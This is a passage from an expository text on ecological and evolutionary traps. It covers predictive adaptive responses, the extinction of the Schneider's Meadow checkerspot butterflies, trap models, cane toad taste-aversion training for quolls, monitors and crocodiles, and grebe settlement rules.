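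One reply is that a fetus may respond to something more stable than this year's harvest. In *Environmental Quality, Developmental Plasticity and the Thrifty Phenotype*, Wells (2007) compares four models of the thrifty phenotype. Bateson's "weather forecast" and Gluckman and Hanson's predictive response emphasize future conditions. Wells's own model, based on the mother's fitness, and Kuzawa's, based on inertia across generations, emphasize information about the past. If a mother's body reflects conditions over her whole life, or her own mother's, it averages over many years and could track slow changes that would not show up in a single year.

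The Dutch results fit this reply poorly. The mothers had been adequately fed before the famine, so six months of it would have changed their lifetime average nutrition little, and a fetus that relied on that average should have developed much as usual. Perhaps the famine was too severe for any mother's body to shield the fetus, but then the effects look more like damage than a prediction.

Long delays cannot fully explain the weak evidence, because the experiments on short-lived species also found little benefit from matching. Some of those experiments may have used conditions that never reliably predicted later conditions in the wild. Hayward and Lummaa add that a predictive response should evolve only where conditions vary predictably.

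### Predicting the body instead of the world

Early hardship can also help predict the future state of a person's body. If it does lasting damage, the person's health is likely to fail sooner, even if food is plentiful later, so having children earlier may be an advantage. Nettle and colleagues call this an internal predictive adaptive response. In *Why Are Childhood Family Factors Associated With Timing of Maturation?*, Rickard, Frankenhuis and Nettle propose that it partly explains why family circumstances in childhood are linked to the age at which people mature.

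Suppose, using invented numbers, that an undamaged woman has a 98% chance of surviving each year and a damaged woman has a 95% chance. If both delay their first child by ten years, the undamaged woman has an 82% chance of living to have it and the damaged woman has a 60% chance. The benefits of waiting, such as more help or experience, therefore have to be much larger to justify the delay for a woman in poor health.

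This kind of prediction does not need a stable environment, because a person carries the damage from childhood into adulthood. In Nettle and colleagues' model, it can evolve if early experience determines a significant fraction of the variation in adult survival. Early hardship affects the lifespan of baboons at Amboseli, which suggests that this condition could hold in some primates, but this evidence does not show whether early hardship leads the baboons to breed sooner.

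Prediction about the body is hard to distinguish from prediction about the world, since both lead to faster growth or earlier reproduction. Berghänel, Heistermann and colleagues (2016), in *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate*, note that constraint during development should instead slow growth, so faster growth after prenatal stress is some evidence for prediction of either sort. The two kinds of prediction differ when conditions improve. Plentiful food would make a forecast of scarcity wrong, but it would not repair a damaged pancreas, so reproducing earlier could still be better. If people in the famine cohorts were responding to a prediction about their bodies, their diabetes would be part of the damage, and any adaptive response would be in when they had children, which blood glucose measurements cannot show.

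## Edith's checkerspot butterfly and the fate of trapped populations

Hunger before birth harmed people's health in middle age, but nobody has shown that it reduced how many children they had. By contrast, a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly at a meadow in Carson City, Nevada, died out after it evolved a preference for an introduced plant that later became unsuitable for its young. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes the sequence from the first signs of the new preference to the extinction and what came after.

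### A better plant than the native one

Edith's checkerspot (*Euphydryas editha*) lives in scattered, mostly isolated populations across western North America and produces one generation a year. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* reports that 43 of 57 sampled populations used a single type of host plant. Eggs take about two weeks to hatch, and the larvae feed for another two before they are big enough to go dormant. A plant is therefore useful only if it stays edible for about a month after a female lays eggs on it.

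At Schneider's Meadow the traditional host was *Collinsia parviflora*, a small native annual that withers early. A larva that feeds for longer can become a more fertile adult, but that adult lays its eggs later, and more of its young starve when the *Collinsia* withers. Cattle ranching then brought in a European plantain, *Plantago lanceolata*, which stayed green for as long as the larvae were feeding.

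Larvae grew about 18% more slowly on plantain, but more of them survived. In the 1980s, researchers got females to lay eggs on randomly chosen plants in the meadow, or put newly hatched larvae on them, and recorded which groups survived.

| Year | Period covered | Groups surviving on *Collinsia* | Groups surviving on plantain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Egg to second larval stage | 33% | 70% |
| 1982 | Egg to second larval stage | 17% | 55% |
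| 1985 | First ten days after hatching | 62% | 84% |
| 1986 | Egg to second larval stage | 29% | 80% |

The butterflies did not have to adapt to plantain to get this benefit. Larvae from a population that had never been exposed to the plant survived on it as well as local larvae did.

### Twenty-five years of selection for plantain

To test a female's preference, the researchers showed her the two plants in turn. If she curled her abdomen and extended her egg-laying organ for three seconds, they counted the plant as accepted and moved her before she could lay. A female that accepted one plant and then rejected the other preferred the first.

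In populations without plantain, no female preferred it, though about 20% accepted both plants equally. At Schneider's Meadow about 7% already preferred plantain in 1982, and around 50% did by 1990. In 2005 and 2007 every female tested preferred it. The testers knew what year it was, so they could have been biased, but the larvae in the field support their results, since all of them were on plantain in 2007.

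The change was at least partly genetic. The estimated heritability of the preference was 0.9, and when researchers raised the offspring of wild butterflies on *Collinsia* in the laboratory, those from 1990 preferred plantain significantly more than those from 1983. Selection was strong enough to produce the change. If daughters inherited their mothers' preference, a rise from 7% to 50% in eight generations would require plantain-preferring females to leave about 1.4 times as many descendants per generation as the others. Most of the survival differences in the table are larger than that.

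Each step was an improvement under the conditions of the time, so selection could not preserve a safeguard. Suppose one line of females had kept laying half their eggs on each plant. At the survival rates of 1982, 36% of their groups would have survived, compared with 55% for females that used only plantain. If that difference had held every year, the line that used both plants would have shrunk, relative to the plantain-only line, to about one five-thousandth of its initial size in 20 generations. Selection acts on differences in survival that have already occurred, so it could not favor keeping a second host that might be needed if the ranch changed hands.

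Singer, Thomas and Parmesan had warned of this in 1993, writing that the butterflies risked becoming dependent on a form of land management that people could change faster than the insects could evolve.

### The end of grazing

After the owner of the meadow died, the new owners kept no cattle there, and in late 2005 the meadow began to fill with grass. By March 2007, taller vegetation surrounded 96% of the plantains the researchers found, compared with less than 10% in 2005. The *Collinsia* grew mostly in dry sagebrush around the edge, where the grass did not spread, and only about 10% of it was overgrown.

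Checkerspot larvae need warmth. In 2015 Singer and Parmesan measured temperatures at the height where females lay eggs. The temperature around exposed plantains was 13.4 °C above that of the surrounding air, compared with only 6.0 °C around plantains overgrown with grass. The grass also made the plants harder for females and larvae to find.

The researchers found 38 groups of eggs or larvae in 2007, but none in 2008, 2009, 2010 or 2012. Young larvae live together in conspicuous webs, so a thorough search is unlikely to miss a whole population. The grass had already thinned by 2008, when fewer than a fifth of the plantains were overgrown. The meadow would have been suitable again for a population that had survived two bad seasons.

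Singer and Parmesan attribute the extinction to the grass by analogy with other warmth-loving butterflies, including the large blue, which disappeared from Britain after disease killed the rabbits that kept its grassland short. They did not measure survival on the overgrown plants. The timing makes their explanation convincing, but there is less evidence that the grass caused the extinction than there is for the evolution that preceded it.

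They think the butterflies would probably have survived if some had still used *Collinsia*. But plantain may also have saved the population earlier. In January 1988, temperatures nearby fell to −25 °C with no snow to insulate the ground, and a search of 20,000 square metres that year found four groups of larvae. The survivors were in a small sheltered area where no *Collinsia* grew. A population that used only *Collinsia* might have died out then, although the adults in that area could have fed on *Collinsia* elsewhere as larvae.

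Checkerspots returned to the meadow in 2013 and 2014. A full search in 2014 found nine webs, all on *Collinsia*. The nearest known population of the same subspecies was 37.7 km away, which astonished the researchers, because related butterflies in California had spread only 4.5 km in ten years. A fire at that population's site in 2012 had made the *Collinsia* larger and longer-lived. Butterfly numbers there boomed as a result, and some of those butterflies may have colonized the meadow. Plantain still grows in the meadow, so the same sequence could start again.

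### Was the plantain a trap?

Singer and Parmesan write that the case fits no published definition of an evolutionary trap, because the new plant was good for the butterflies from the start. That is true of the years before 2005, when plantain was the better choice. The last two seasons look like an ordinary severe trap, because plantain had become worse, its cues still attracted females, and *Collinsia* was still growing in the sun nearby. However, there is no comparison of survival on the two plants in those seasons. *Collinsia* was never very good, and in 1982 only 4% of individuals on it reached the second larval stage. Overgrown plantain would have had to be even worse, and it probably was, since the whole population disappeared.

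This trap formed in an unusual way. The checkerspots evolved their preference for plantain in response to the same plant that later trapped them, whereas mayflies were attracted to smooth, dark surfaces before there were roads. *A poison'd chalice tale* describes the switch to plantain as one of six host plant changes researchers have observed in the species over 50 years. Grassland butterflies in Europe may have come to depend on haymaking and grazing in the same way, but according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*, that dependence evolved before anyone could document it.

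### Why a preferred bad habitat drains a population

*When good animals love bad habitats*, a review of ecological traps in conservation, concludes from theory that a trap will usually drive a local population extinct. Ecologists call a habitat where deaths outnumber births a sink, and they call it an attractive sink if animals also prefer it. Animals mostly settle in an ordinary sink when they find no room elsewhere, but an attractive sink also draws animals that could have bred successfully in other habitat.

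Suppose a landscape has 200 good territories, where the population grows by 20% a year, and 100 bad ones, where it shrinks by 30%. Animals fill the habitat they prefer before using the other.

| Animals | Share in bad habitat if they avoid it | Yearly growth factor | Share in bad habitat if they prefer it | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 33% | 1.03 | 33% | 1.03 |
| 250 | 20% | 1.10 | 40% | 1.00 |
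| 200 | 0% | 1.20 | 50% | 0.95 |
| 150 | 0% | 1.20 | 67% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0% | 1.20 | 100% | 0.70 |

Preference makes no difference when the landscape is full. When numbers fall, animals that avoid the bad habitat leave it, and the population recovers. If the animals prefer the bad habitat, a larger share of them settle there, because they have fewer competitors for it. A hard winter that reduced a population with this preference from 300 to 240 would start a decline to zero, even with all 200 good territories intact.

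Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, described this mechanism as a new kind of Allee effect, a fall in population growth when numbers are low. In their model, territories vary in quality within each habitat, and people then degrade the habitat that used to be better. With moderate damage, the population can settle at either a high or a very low level, and a run of bad luck can shift it from one to the other. With severe damage, the population is certain to go extinct if the animals keep their old preference, even in an example where the undamaged habitat could have supported more than half of the original population.

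Animals can also be drawn to a habitat partly by the other animals in it. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss in a coral reef fish* reports that young fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were there.

Kokko and Sutherland compared three ways a population could escape a trap. Natural selection worked best in short-lived species whose preferences varied a lot genetically. In long-lived species, individual flexibility worked better, such as switching habitat after a failed breeding attempt. Overall, the simplest rule was usually the best, which was for animals to prefer the type of habitat they were born in. The better habitat produces more young, so most of the next generation prefers it without having learned anything about its quality. This rule worked almost as well as perfect knowledge of habitat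 quality.

### A race between decline and evolution

A trap that kills animals also selects for those that avoid it, so the population may evolve a safer preference before it disappears. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, followed both processes at once with the Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change:

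w̄Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is an individual's fitness, and a bar marks the population average. The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is negative if individuals with more of the trait leave fewer offspring. The last term covers differences between parents and their offspring, such as those from mutation.

Let *z* be the probability that a bird chooses the trap when both habitats are equally available. Suppose that half the birds have a *z* of 0.8 and half have 0.4, that fitness is 0.80 in the trap and 1.02 outside it, and that offspring inherit *z* exactly. Expected fitness is then 0.844 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, with an average of 0.888. The covariance between *z* and fitness is −0.0088, so in one generation the average preference falls by 0.0088/0.888, or about 0.01, from 0.60 to 0.59. Over the same generation, the population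 shrinks by 11%.

Fletcher and colleagues simulated a landscape with room for about 1,000 territorial birds, with a growth factor of 1.07 in the best habitat and 1.02 in a moderate one. After 20 normal years, they created a trap in one of two ways and ran the model for another 100 years. In a degradation trap, growth in the best habitat fell below replacement, but the birds still preferred it. In a novel-habitat trap, the original habitats did not change, but land that had been useless to the birds became attractive and deadly. The amount and quality of trap habitat were the same in both.

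Populations were more likely to go extinct in degradation traps than in novel ones. One reason may be that degradation removes the best habitat as well as creating a trap. If the growth factor in the trap is 0.8 and all other birds use the best habitat left, a population facing a novel trap can sustain itself with up to 26% of its members in the trap, because the rest still grow by 7%. After degradation, the rest grow by only 2%, and the limit is 9%. Selection against preferring the trap is also weaker, because the other available habitat is not as good. Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference is therefore built into the comparison.

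Many simulated populations escaped through rapid evolution. This may help explain why so many species persist in landscapes drastically altered by people, and the city moths that fly less to light could be a real example. But escape requires variation, because if every individual has the same preference, the covariance is zero regardless of the trap's effects. By 2005, selection had removed the checkerspot females that still preferred *Collinsia*, leaving almost no variation in preference, and the population had only about two generations in which to change.

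### Mites that did not change their minds

Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, tried to make a preference evolve in two-spotted spider mites from a stock that lived on tomato, but failed. In each generation, they put 100 females from each population on a small strip of film between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf, and counted the mites on each plant after 24 hours. Depending on the treatment, they let only the mites on tomato breed, let only those on cucumber breed, or alternated the favoured plant. Each treatment had four populations, and all the young grew up on tomato.

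After ten generations the three treatments did not differ convincingly. Most mites still chose cucumber, even in populations where every mite that did so had failed to breed. At the start, females had about as many offspring on cucumber as on tomato, but by the end they had fewer on cucumber. The preference had therefore become a trap even though the plants had not changed.

The mites' performance also shifted in the stock population, which the researchers had left alone, so selection on choice did not cause the shift. They suggest that chance genetic change reduced performance in general, while living on tomato maintained the mites' ability to use it. Preference most likely stayed the same because the founding mites varied too little in the relevant genes. A small population recovering from a crash could have the same problem.

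Mites raised on cucumber did choose it more often than those raised on tomato. Mortier and Bonte expect traps based on early experience to fade, for the reason Kokko and Sutherland gave: a few individuals end up on the better plant by accident, and their many offspring prefer it. A population with a fixed genetic preference cannot escape this way. The mites seem to have both kinds of preference, although confirming this would have required a test with mites raised on a third plant.

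### When evolving plasticity helps

Evolutionary rescue is adaptation fast enough to save a population that would otherwise die out. Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016), in *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, asked whether it helps if organisms can evolve a stronger response to a cue. In their model, a cue *ε* during development sets an individual's trait permanently:

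*z* = *a* + *bε*.

The height (*a*) and slope (*b*) of the reaction norm both vary genetically. If a slope of 1 is a full response, the best slope in a settled environment equals the predictability (ρ), which is the correlation between the cue and later conditions.

Then average conditions suddenly move far outside the familiar range. The cue now has an extreme value, so individuals with a steeper slope come much closer to the new optimum and survive. The average slope quickly rises to nearly 1, which brings the average trait close to the optimum. Without this change, the population might die out before it could adapt in other ways.

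The disadvantage is that the organisms now also respond almost fully to every random fluctuation in the cue. If the fluctuations have variance σ², and *a* stays fixed, the gap between trait and optimum varies by

σ²(1 + *b*² − 2*b*ρ).

| Predictability after the change (ρ) | No response (*b* = 0) | Best response (*b* = ρ) | Full response (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00σ² | 0.19σ² | 0.20σ² |
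| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 0.75σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 0.2 | 1.00σ² | 0.96σ² | 1.60σ² |

A full response is nearly ideal when the new environment is predictable. In an unpredictable environment, the steep slope that saved the population in the first generations makes later generations miss the optimum by more than if they had ignored the fluctuations, and the slope evolves back down only slowly. Ashander and colleagues found that the population persists only if predictability exceeds a critical level, which depends on other conditions, such as the size of the shift and how fast the population can grow.

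The effect of genetic variation in slope also depended on a population's history. Such variation greatly reduced the early risk of extinction in populations that had started with little plasticity. In populations that were already highly plastic, it had little early benefit and could lower long-term growth if the new environment was hard to predict.

All of this assumes that unfamiliar conditions expose previously hidden genetic differences. Ashander and colleagues note that studies find the opposite about as often, and they expect evolving plasticity to have little influence on rescue in those cases. The model also assumes that the old response is at least in the right direction, which is not true of mayflies attracted to roads.

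### Traps in linked populations

The checkerspot returned to Schneider's Meadow because other populations still existed. Ecologists call a set of local populations connected by migrants a metapopulation. In *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015) simulated metapopulations with up to 50 habitat patches. They ran each metapopulation with and without traps and obtained 2,688 usable comparisons. Traps almost always did harm, and the median loss in growth rate was about 45%.

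Populations fared worst when traps were common, attractive and very harmful. Hale and colleagues found that when patches varied continuously in quality, the damage grew with the share of traps, with no threshold like the 30% of habitat in earlier simulations.

In these simulations, species that travel widely suffered more from traps, probably because they came across more of them and fewer of their young stayed in good patches. Biologists often expect such species to cope better with broken-up habitat, because they can recolonise empty patches. A preference for habitat similar to the birthplace usually weakened the effect of traps, as Kokko and Sutherland had found, but sometimes made it worse.

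In rare cases a trap helped, mainly when it lay in the middle of the network and did little harm to the animals that settled there. It then served as a stepping stone between good patches, and conservation managers who removed it could cut off the populations on either side.

### City beetles and dog dung

Robertson and Blumstein point out that the evidence that traps threaten whole populations comes almost entirely from simulations like these. Real populations may have buffers that the models omit. For example, great tit fledglings survive better when there are fewer of them. Field studies more often show that individuals make a harmful choice without showing what happens to the population.

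A study of dung beetles in Worcester, Massachusetts, is a recent example. Female *Onthophagus orpheus* dig tunnels under dung and pack it into brood balls, each containing one egg. In *Dog Waste Creates a Preference-Performance Mismatch for Urban Dung Beetles*, McCullough, Altopp and colleagues (2026) set traps baited with dog or cow dung in two urban forests. Of the 452 beetles they caught, 67% came to dog dung. The beetles clearly preferred dog dung in four of the five months but showed no preference in July, when they were most abundant.

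In the laboratory, females were given one kind of dung for a week and then the other, and they made about as many brood balls with each. Young raised on dog dung developed slightly faster (62.0 days compared with 64.6) and became larger adults, which are usually signs of good dung. But 59.3% of the dog dung brood balls failed, compared with 25.0% of the cow dung ones. To make up for this, each survivor from dog dung would have to leave about 84% more offspring than a survivor from cow dung, and larger size alone is unlikely to make that much difference.

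The loss of daughters was even greater, with about 64 females emerging per 100 brood balls of cow dung and about 19 per 100 of dog dung. McCullough and colleagues suspect that females are more likely to die on dog dung, but female deaths cannot be the whole explanation, because dog dung also produced about twice as many males per brood ball as cow dung. The sex ratio on cow dung was unusual too, with 15% males compared with 38% among adults in the field.

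These results meet the basic requirements for a severe trap, but the comparison is narrow. Both kinds of dung are foreign to the species, whose natural food is unknown and may include deer and coyote droppings. If city beetles can find little except dog dung, using it may be their best choice. All the dog dung also came from one dog. McCullough and colleagues do not know why the young died, but suggest parasite medicines and microplastics among the possible causes. Many dogs receive drugs of a type that kills insect larvae in livestock dung.

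The study did not measure whether the population is declining, and *O. orpheus* is still the most abundant dung beetle in the region's urban forests. The species' prospects depend on how many broods end up in dog dung, which nobody has counted. If medicines are responsible, dung from untreated dogs might be as good for the beetles as it seems to them.

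## Cane toads and whether learning offers a way out

An animal that learns can correct a mistake within days, while a population needs generations to evolve out of a trap. But learning is difficult with cane toads in northern Australia, because a native predator that attacks an adult toad usually dies before it can learn from the attack.

People brought cane toads to Queensland in 1935 to control pests, and the toads have since spread across the tropical north. Their poison is very different from the toxins of native frogs. The northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial that eats fruit, insects, lizards and frogs, attacks a toad as it would a frog and is poisoned. Soon after toads reached Kakadu National Park, quoll numbers crashed and several populations disappeared. Doody, McHenry and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of invasive cane toads on an Endangered marsupial predator*, found similarly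 rapid declines as toads moved into the Kimberley region of Western Australia. Freshwater crocodiles and large monitor lizards (goannas) also die from attacking toads. A quoll with other food available would do better to leave toads alone, so attacking them is a severe trap.

### What an animal needs in order to learn

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four steps. An animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences an outcome and adjusts its behaviour. If any step fails, the mistake continues. In muddy water, for example, fathead minnows cannot see a new predator well enough to learn to avoid it. A frog that lays eggs in a pond that will dry up too soon often leaves before the tadpoles die, so it never experiences the outcome. A quoll that bites a large toad completes the first three steps but dies before it can adjust its behaviour.

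The review calls this a single-opportunity trap, a term that also covers choices an animal makes only once in its life. For example, a mayfly that lays its only packet of eggs on a road could not use anything it learned from the mistake.

An animal that gets several chances to learn may still misread the results. If a food has always varied in quality but been good on average, a run of bad meals looks like bad luck, and the animal keeps eating the food. Learning can also lead animals into traps, as may have happened with the gannets that follow trawlers.

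The review lists three kinds of error, which need different kinds of experience to correct.

| Error | Example | What the animal would have to experience | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a bad option | A quoll eats a toad | Harm that it survives and can connect to the toad | The first attack kills it |
| Avoiding or ignoring a good option | A bird refuses an edible new food | A rewarding first try | It never tries the food |
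| Reacting to something neutral | A penguin is stressed by passing tourists | Repeated meetings in which nothing happens | It flees before it can find out |

An animal that avoids a good option gets no bad result to learn from, so it can keep making the mistake for life unless it occasionally tries the option. Suppose a familiar food is worth 5 units a day, and a new food has a 10% chance of being worth 9 and is otherwise worth 1. Trying the new food for a day loses 3.2 units on average, but has a 10% chance of gaining the animal 4 units on every later day. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the animal has more than eight days left to use what it learns. If the new food might be deadly, a long life may not justify the trial, because the animal also has more to lose. In this example, a chance of death above 8% makes the trial not worthwhile however long the animal would otherwise live. Species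 that evolved among many poisonous foods may therefore ignore a safe new one.

### Quolls that got sick before release

A quoll can be taught to avoid cane toads only if it survives eating its first one. Conditioned taste aversion is the tendency of animals to avoid a food that has made them ill, often after a single meal. In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) used it to train captive-raised young quolls near Darwin. They gave 31 quolls a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, too small to kill them, with a nausea-inducing drug added, and left another 31 untrained. They then put radio collars on all 62 and released them where toads were common.

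| Group | Known to have died from toads | Estimated chance of surviving each day |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained males | 5 | 58% |
| Trained males | 2 | 88% |
| Untrained females | 0 | 84% |
| Trained females | 0 | 94% |

Some untrained quolls found and attacked toads within hours of release. Males were at greater risk because they tend to bite a large, unfamiliar frog without sniffing it first. Females are more cautious, so they are more likely to survive a first encounter with a toad and learn from it. Losing males matters less for the population because a few males can father many litters.

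The daily survival figures exaggerate the deaths because they count animals that left the area as lost. At 58% daily survival, fewer than one male in 200 would be left after ten days, yet the team found only 5 of the 17 untrained males dead. It is also unclear why trained females did better, since the team traced no female deaths to toads in either group. The nausea-inducing drug also kills parasitic worms, which might have helped a little. The evidence from the males is stronger, because the researchers watched some of them attack toads and die.

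The team followed most animals for only about a week, although at least four quolls were alive four months later. The two trained males that died had attacked large toads. They may not have felt sick enough after the bait, or may not have connected a tiny dead toad with a big one that moved and made sounds.

### A field trial that went the wrong way

Conservation managers cannot catch and train every wild quoll, so researchers developed a bait sausage made of toad meat and the drug. Indigo, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Not such silly sausages*, found evidence that quolls avoided toads after eating the bait. At one gorge in the Kimberley, half of the wild quolls ate the sausages, according to *Can we mitigate cane toad impacts on northern quolls?* (2015).

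Indigo (2023), in *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, reports a trial in which the team put out baits for three quoll populations between November 2015 and November 2017 and left four others unbaited. They used camera traps to estimate numbers before and after the toads arrived. Unbaited populations fell by 65% and baited ones by 94%.

One likely reason for the failure is that the quolls' aversion faded. In the team's trials, most animals lost it within 120 days, so a quoll that ate a sausage in the dry season could have been willing to eat toads again by the time it met one. The dose may also have been too low. If so, the baits could have done harm, because a quoll that eats toad meat without getting sick might learn that toads are food. But the researchers did not assign populations to the two groups at random, so the baited populations may have been in more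 danger from the start. Indigo concludes that only further work with captive animals could determine the cause.

### Lizards that met small toads first

Monitor lizards have done better. About three months before the invasion reached them, Ward-Fear, Pearson and colleagues offered wild yellow-spotted monitors small live toads with most of the venom squeezed out (*Ecological immunization*, 2016). They counted lizards that bit a toad as trained and those that ignored it as untrained. At the southern site, only one of 31 untrained lizards survived longer than 110 days, compared with nine of 16 trained ones, according to *Data from: Ecological immunization* (2015). About 40% of the trained lizards there were still alive after 400 days.

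The lizards in effect chose their own group, which weakens the comparison. However, the trained lizards were the ones that had been willing to attack a toad, so without training they should have been in more danger than the others. Training made no clear difference at the northern site, where toads arrived later and in smaller numbers, and only six of the 19 lizards were trained.

The type of training also matters. Ward-Fear (2016) compared monitors trained on toad sausages with monitors trained on live young toads. A short-term aversion was easy to produce, but training on live toads protected the monitors best in the wild.

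The order in which a predator meets toads may decide whether it can learn. Peek explains that toads usually invade a new area as adults and breed only later, so the first toad a lizard meets is likely to be a deadly one. Suppose a lizard attacks every toad until it either learns or dies. A share *L* of the toads are large enough to kill it, and each small toad teaches it to avoid toads with probability *a*. Every attack ends in death with probability *L*, in a lesson with probability (1 − *L*)*a*, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the lizard learns before it dies is therefore

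(1 − *L*)*a* / ((1 − *L*)*a* + *L*).

If *a* is 0.8, 8% of lizards learn in time when 90% of toads are large, 44% when half are large, and 88% when 10% are large. A lizard with the same ability to learn can therefore be almost certain to die at the invasion front but fairly safe behind it.

Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues (2024), in *Teacher toads*, put this idea into practice by releasing more than 200,000 toad eggs, tadpoles and young toads in three of seven study areas in the Kimberley, ahead of the invasion front. They used cameras to count lizards before and after the adult toads arrived. Monitors almost disappeared from the untreated areas but remained abundant in the treated ones. Seven areas is a small sample, but the difference was large. Live young toads may also work better than baits because a lizard can meet them repeatedly, which would renew a fading aversion.

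### Crocodiles that needed a second lesson

A trial with freshwater crocodiles shows more directly how the aversion develops and fades. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, hung 2,395 toad carcasses over the water in four gorge systems, after removing the poisonous parts and injecting lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the fifth. To check that the crocodiles were not just full, the team also offered chicken on those two nights. In an isolated group of pools, the share of toad baits taken fell from 96% on the first night to 26% on the fifth, while the share of chicken taken fell from 92% to 76%.

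The salty chemical could have taught the crocodiles to avoid the baits without making them avoid living toads, so the death counts matter more.

| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu (baited in late 2021) | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater (never baited) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33% of the population) | No count given |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 died after baiting | 8 (40%) |
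| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

The fall in deaths at Danggu is striking, but nine of the 12 deaths in 2021 came before the baiting ended, and nine is still far fewer than in the previous two years. Something else had probably begun to reduce deaths. Perhaps the crocodiles most likely to eat toads were dead by then. Roundwater was also the only unbaited site, and it held only about 20 crocodiles.

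The team did not bait Danggu again in 2022, and deaths rose. At another gorge, where they repeated the baiting, crocodiles took many baits at first but stopped sooner than they had the year before. Some had presumably forgotten the lesson and relearned it quickly. Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend several years of training, which would also reach young crocodiles that missed the first round.

### Whether the next generation avoids toads

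A learned aversion is of limited use if people have to teach it to every generation. Cremona, Spencer and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the last supper*, followed trained quolls that had been reintroduced to Kakadu. They used genetic tests to identify the mothers of 12 quolls born in the wild, and found that children and grandchildren of trained females had survived among toads without being trained themselves.

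The young may have copied their mothers, or they may have eaten small toads and learned for themselves. They could also have inherited a reluctance to eat toads, if the trained mothers that survived were those with the strongest natural aversion. The family tree is consistent with all three explanations. Indigo suggests that earlier studies may have mistaken an inborn aversion for a lasting learned one.

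*Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader* reports that about 40% of wild monitors in toad-free areas refused a toad leg, although they readily ate other food. In invaded areas, willingness to eat toads disappeared soon after the toads arrived and has stayed minimal for up to 80 years. Learning could explain this, but the same pattern could arise if all the monitors that accepted toads died and the survivors passed on their caution.

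Some quolls seem to inherit a tendency to avoid toads. Australian Wildlife Conservancy notes that a few populations in Queensland have survived alongside toads for decades. In *Targeted gene flow and rapid adaptation in an endangered marsupial* (2018), Kelly and Phillips raised the offspring of quolls from toad-exposed and toad-free populations under the same conditions. Those with toad-exposed parents were much less likely to eat toads. Young with one parent of each kind behaved much like those with two toad-exposed parents, which suggests the trait is dominant, meaning one copy of the gene variant is enough.

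Kelly and Phillips propose moving toad-averse quolls into populations that toads have not yet reached, a strategy conservation biologists call targeted gene flow. Suppose a single dominant variant causes avoidance, and managers add 10 quolls with two copies to 90 quolls with none. If they mate at random, 19% of the next generation carry the variant. If toads then arrive and kill every quoll without it, about 78% of the following generation will avoid toads. With 30 averse quolls among 100, 51% survive the invasion instead of 19%. If the variant were recessive, so that a quoll needed two copies to avoid toads, only 1% would survive with 10 averse quolls and 9% with 30.

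Inherited avoidance protects a quoll the first time it meets a toad of any size, and does not fade after 120 days. But managers have to move the animals at least a generation before the toads arrive, and young from distant populations may be less suited to local conditions. Training can begin later and introduces no outside genes. The two methods could also work together, since training that kept more quolls alive would give natural selection more animals to act on.

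### Grebes with a sensible rule

An animal can complete all four steps of learning and still end up in the trap. Red-necked grebes are long-lived waterbirds that breed on carp ponds in eastern Poland. Farmers stock some ponds with tiny young carp, which grow to a good size for grebe chicks just when the chicks need them. Other ponds hold year-old carp, which attract adult grebes in spring because some are small enough for the adults to eat. But these carp soon grow too large for the chicks, and they eat or drive out the other prey. Grebes show little or no preference between the two kinds of pond.

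Many birds return to a place where they bred well and leave one where they bred badly, a rule biologists call win-stay, lose-switch. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, studied 93 decisions by 53 marked grebes or pairs of grebes about whether to return to a pond. They left poor ponds in 33 of 40 cases and good ponds in only 12 of 53. They also gathered information before moving. Kloskowski saw 16 birds from poor ponds visit other ponds during or just after the breeding season, and 13 of them settled the next year on a pond they had visited.

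Of the 33 ponds the birds moved to, 25 had been good the year before. But farmers change the fish from year to year, and 26 of the 33 were poor when the birds arrived. Of the 40 ponds that had been poor, 21 were now good, so if all 40 birds had stayed, about half would have had a good pond, compared with a fifth of those that moved. The few birds that did stay were not significantly better off, however, so the data do not show that staying is the better rule.

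In the forecast model used earlier for famine and later food supply, a past state is useful only if conditions persist. Lakes usually stay similar from one year to the next, so memory works well there. On the carp ponds, adults remembered past conditions accurately, but those conditions had since changed. Spring food may have made the error worse, since a pond that had just turned poor still offered adults plenty to eat, which matched their memory of it as good. Relying on memory is hard to unlearn because the ponds change irregularly, and it is rewarded whenever a good pond stays good for two years.

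### Changing the trap instead of the animal

Where learning fails, people can change the trap. Robertson and Blumstein describe four general ways to do so in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*.

| Method | Trap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Make the bad option less attractive | Lit beaches draw turtle hatchlings inland | Shield lamps and use longer wavelengths |
| Make the bad option less harmful | Young penguins feed where fish are scarce | Restrict fishing |
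| Limit access to it | Endangered beetles lay eggs in logs that go to sawmills | Store the logs away from the beetles |
| Make a better option more attractive | Bridge lamps draw mayflies away from the river | Put lamps near the water |

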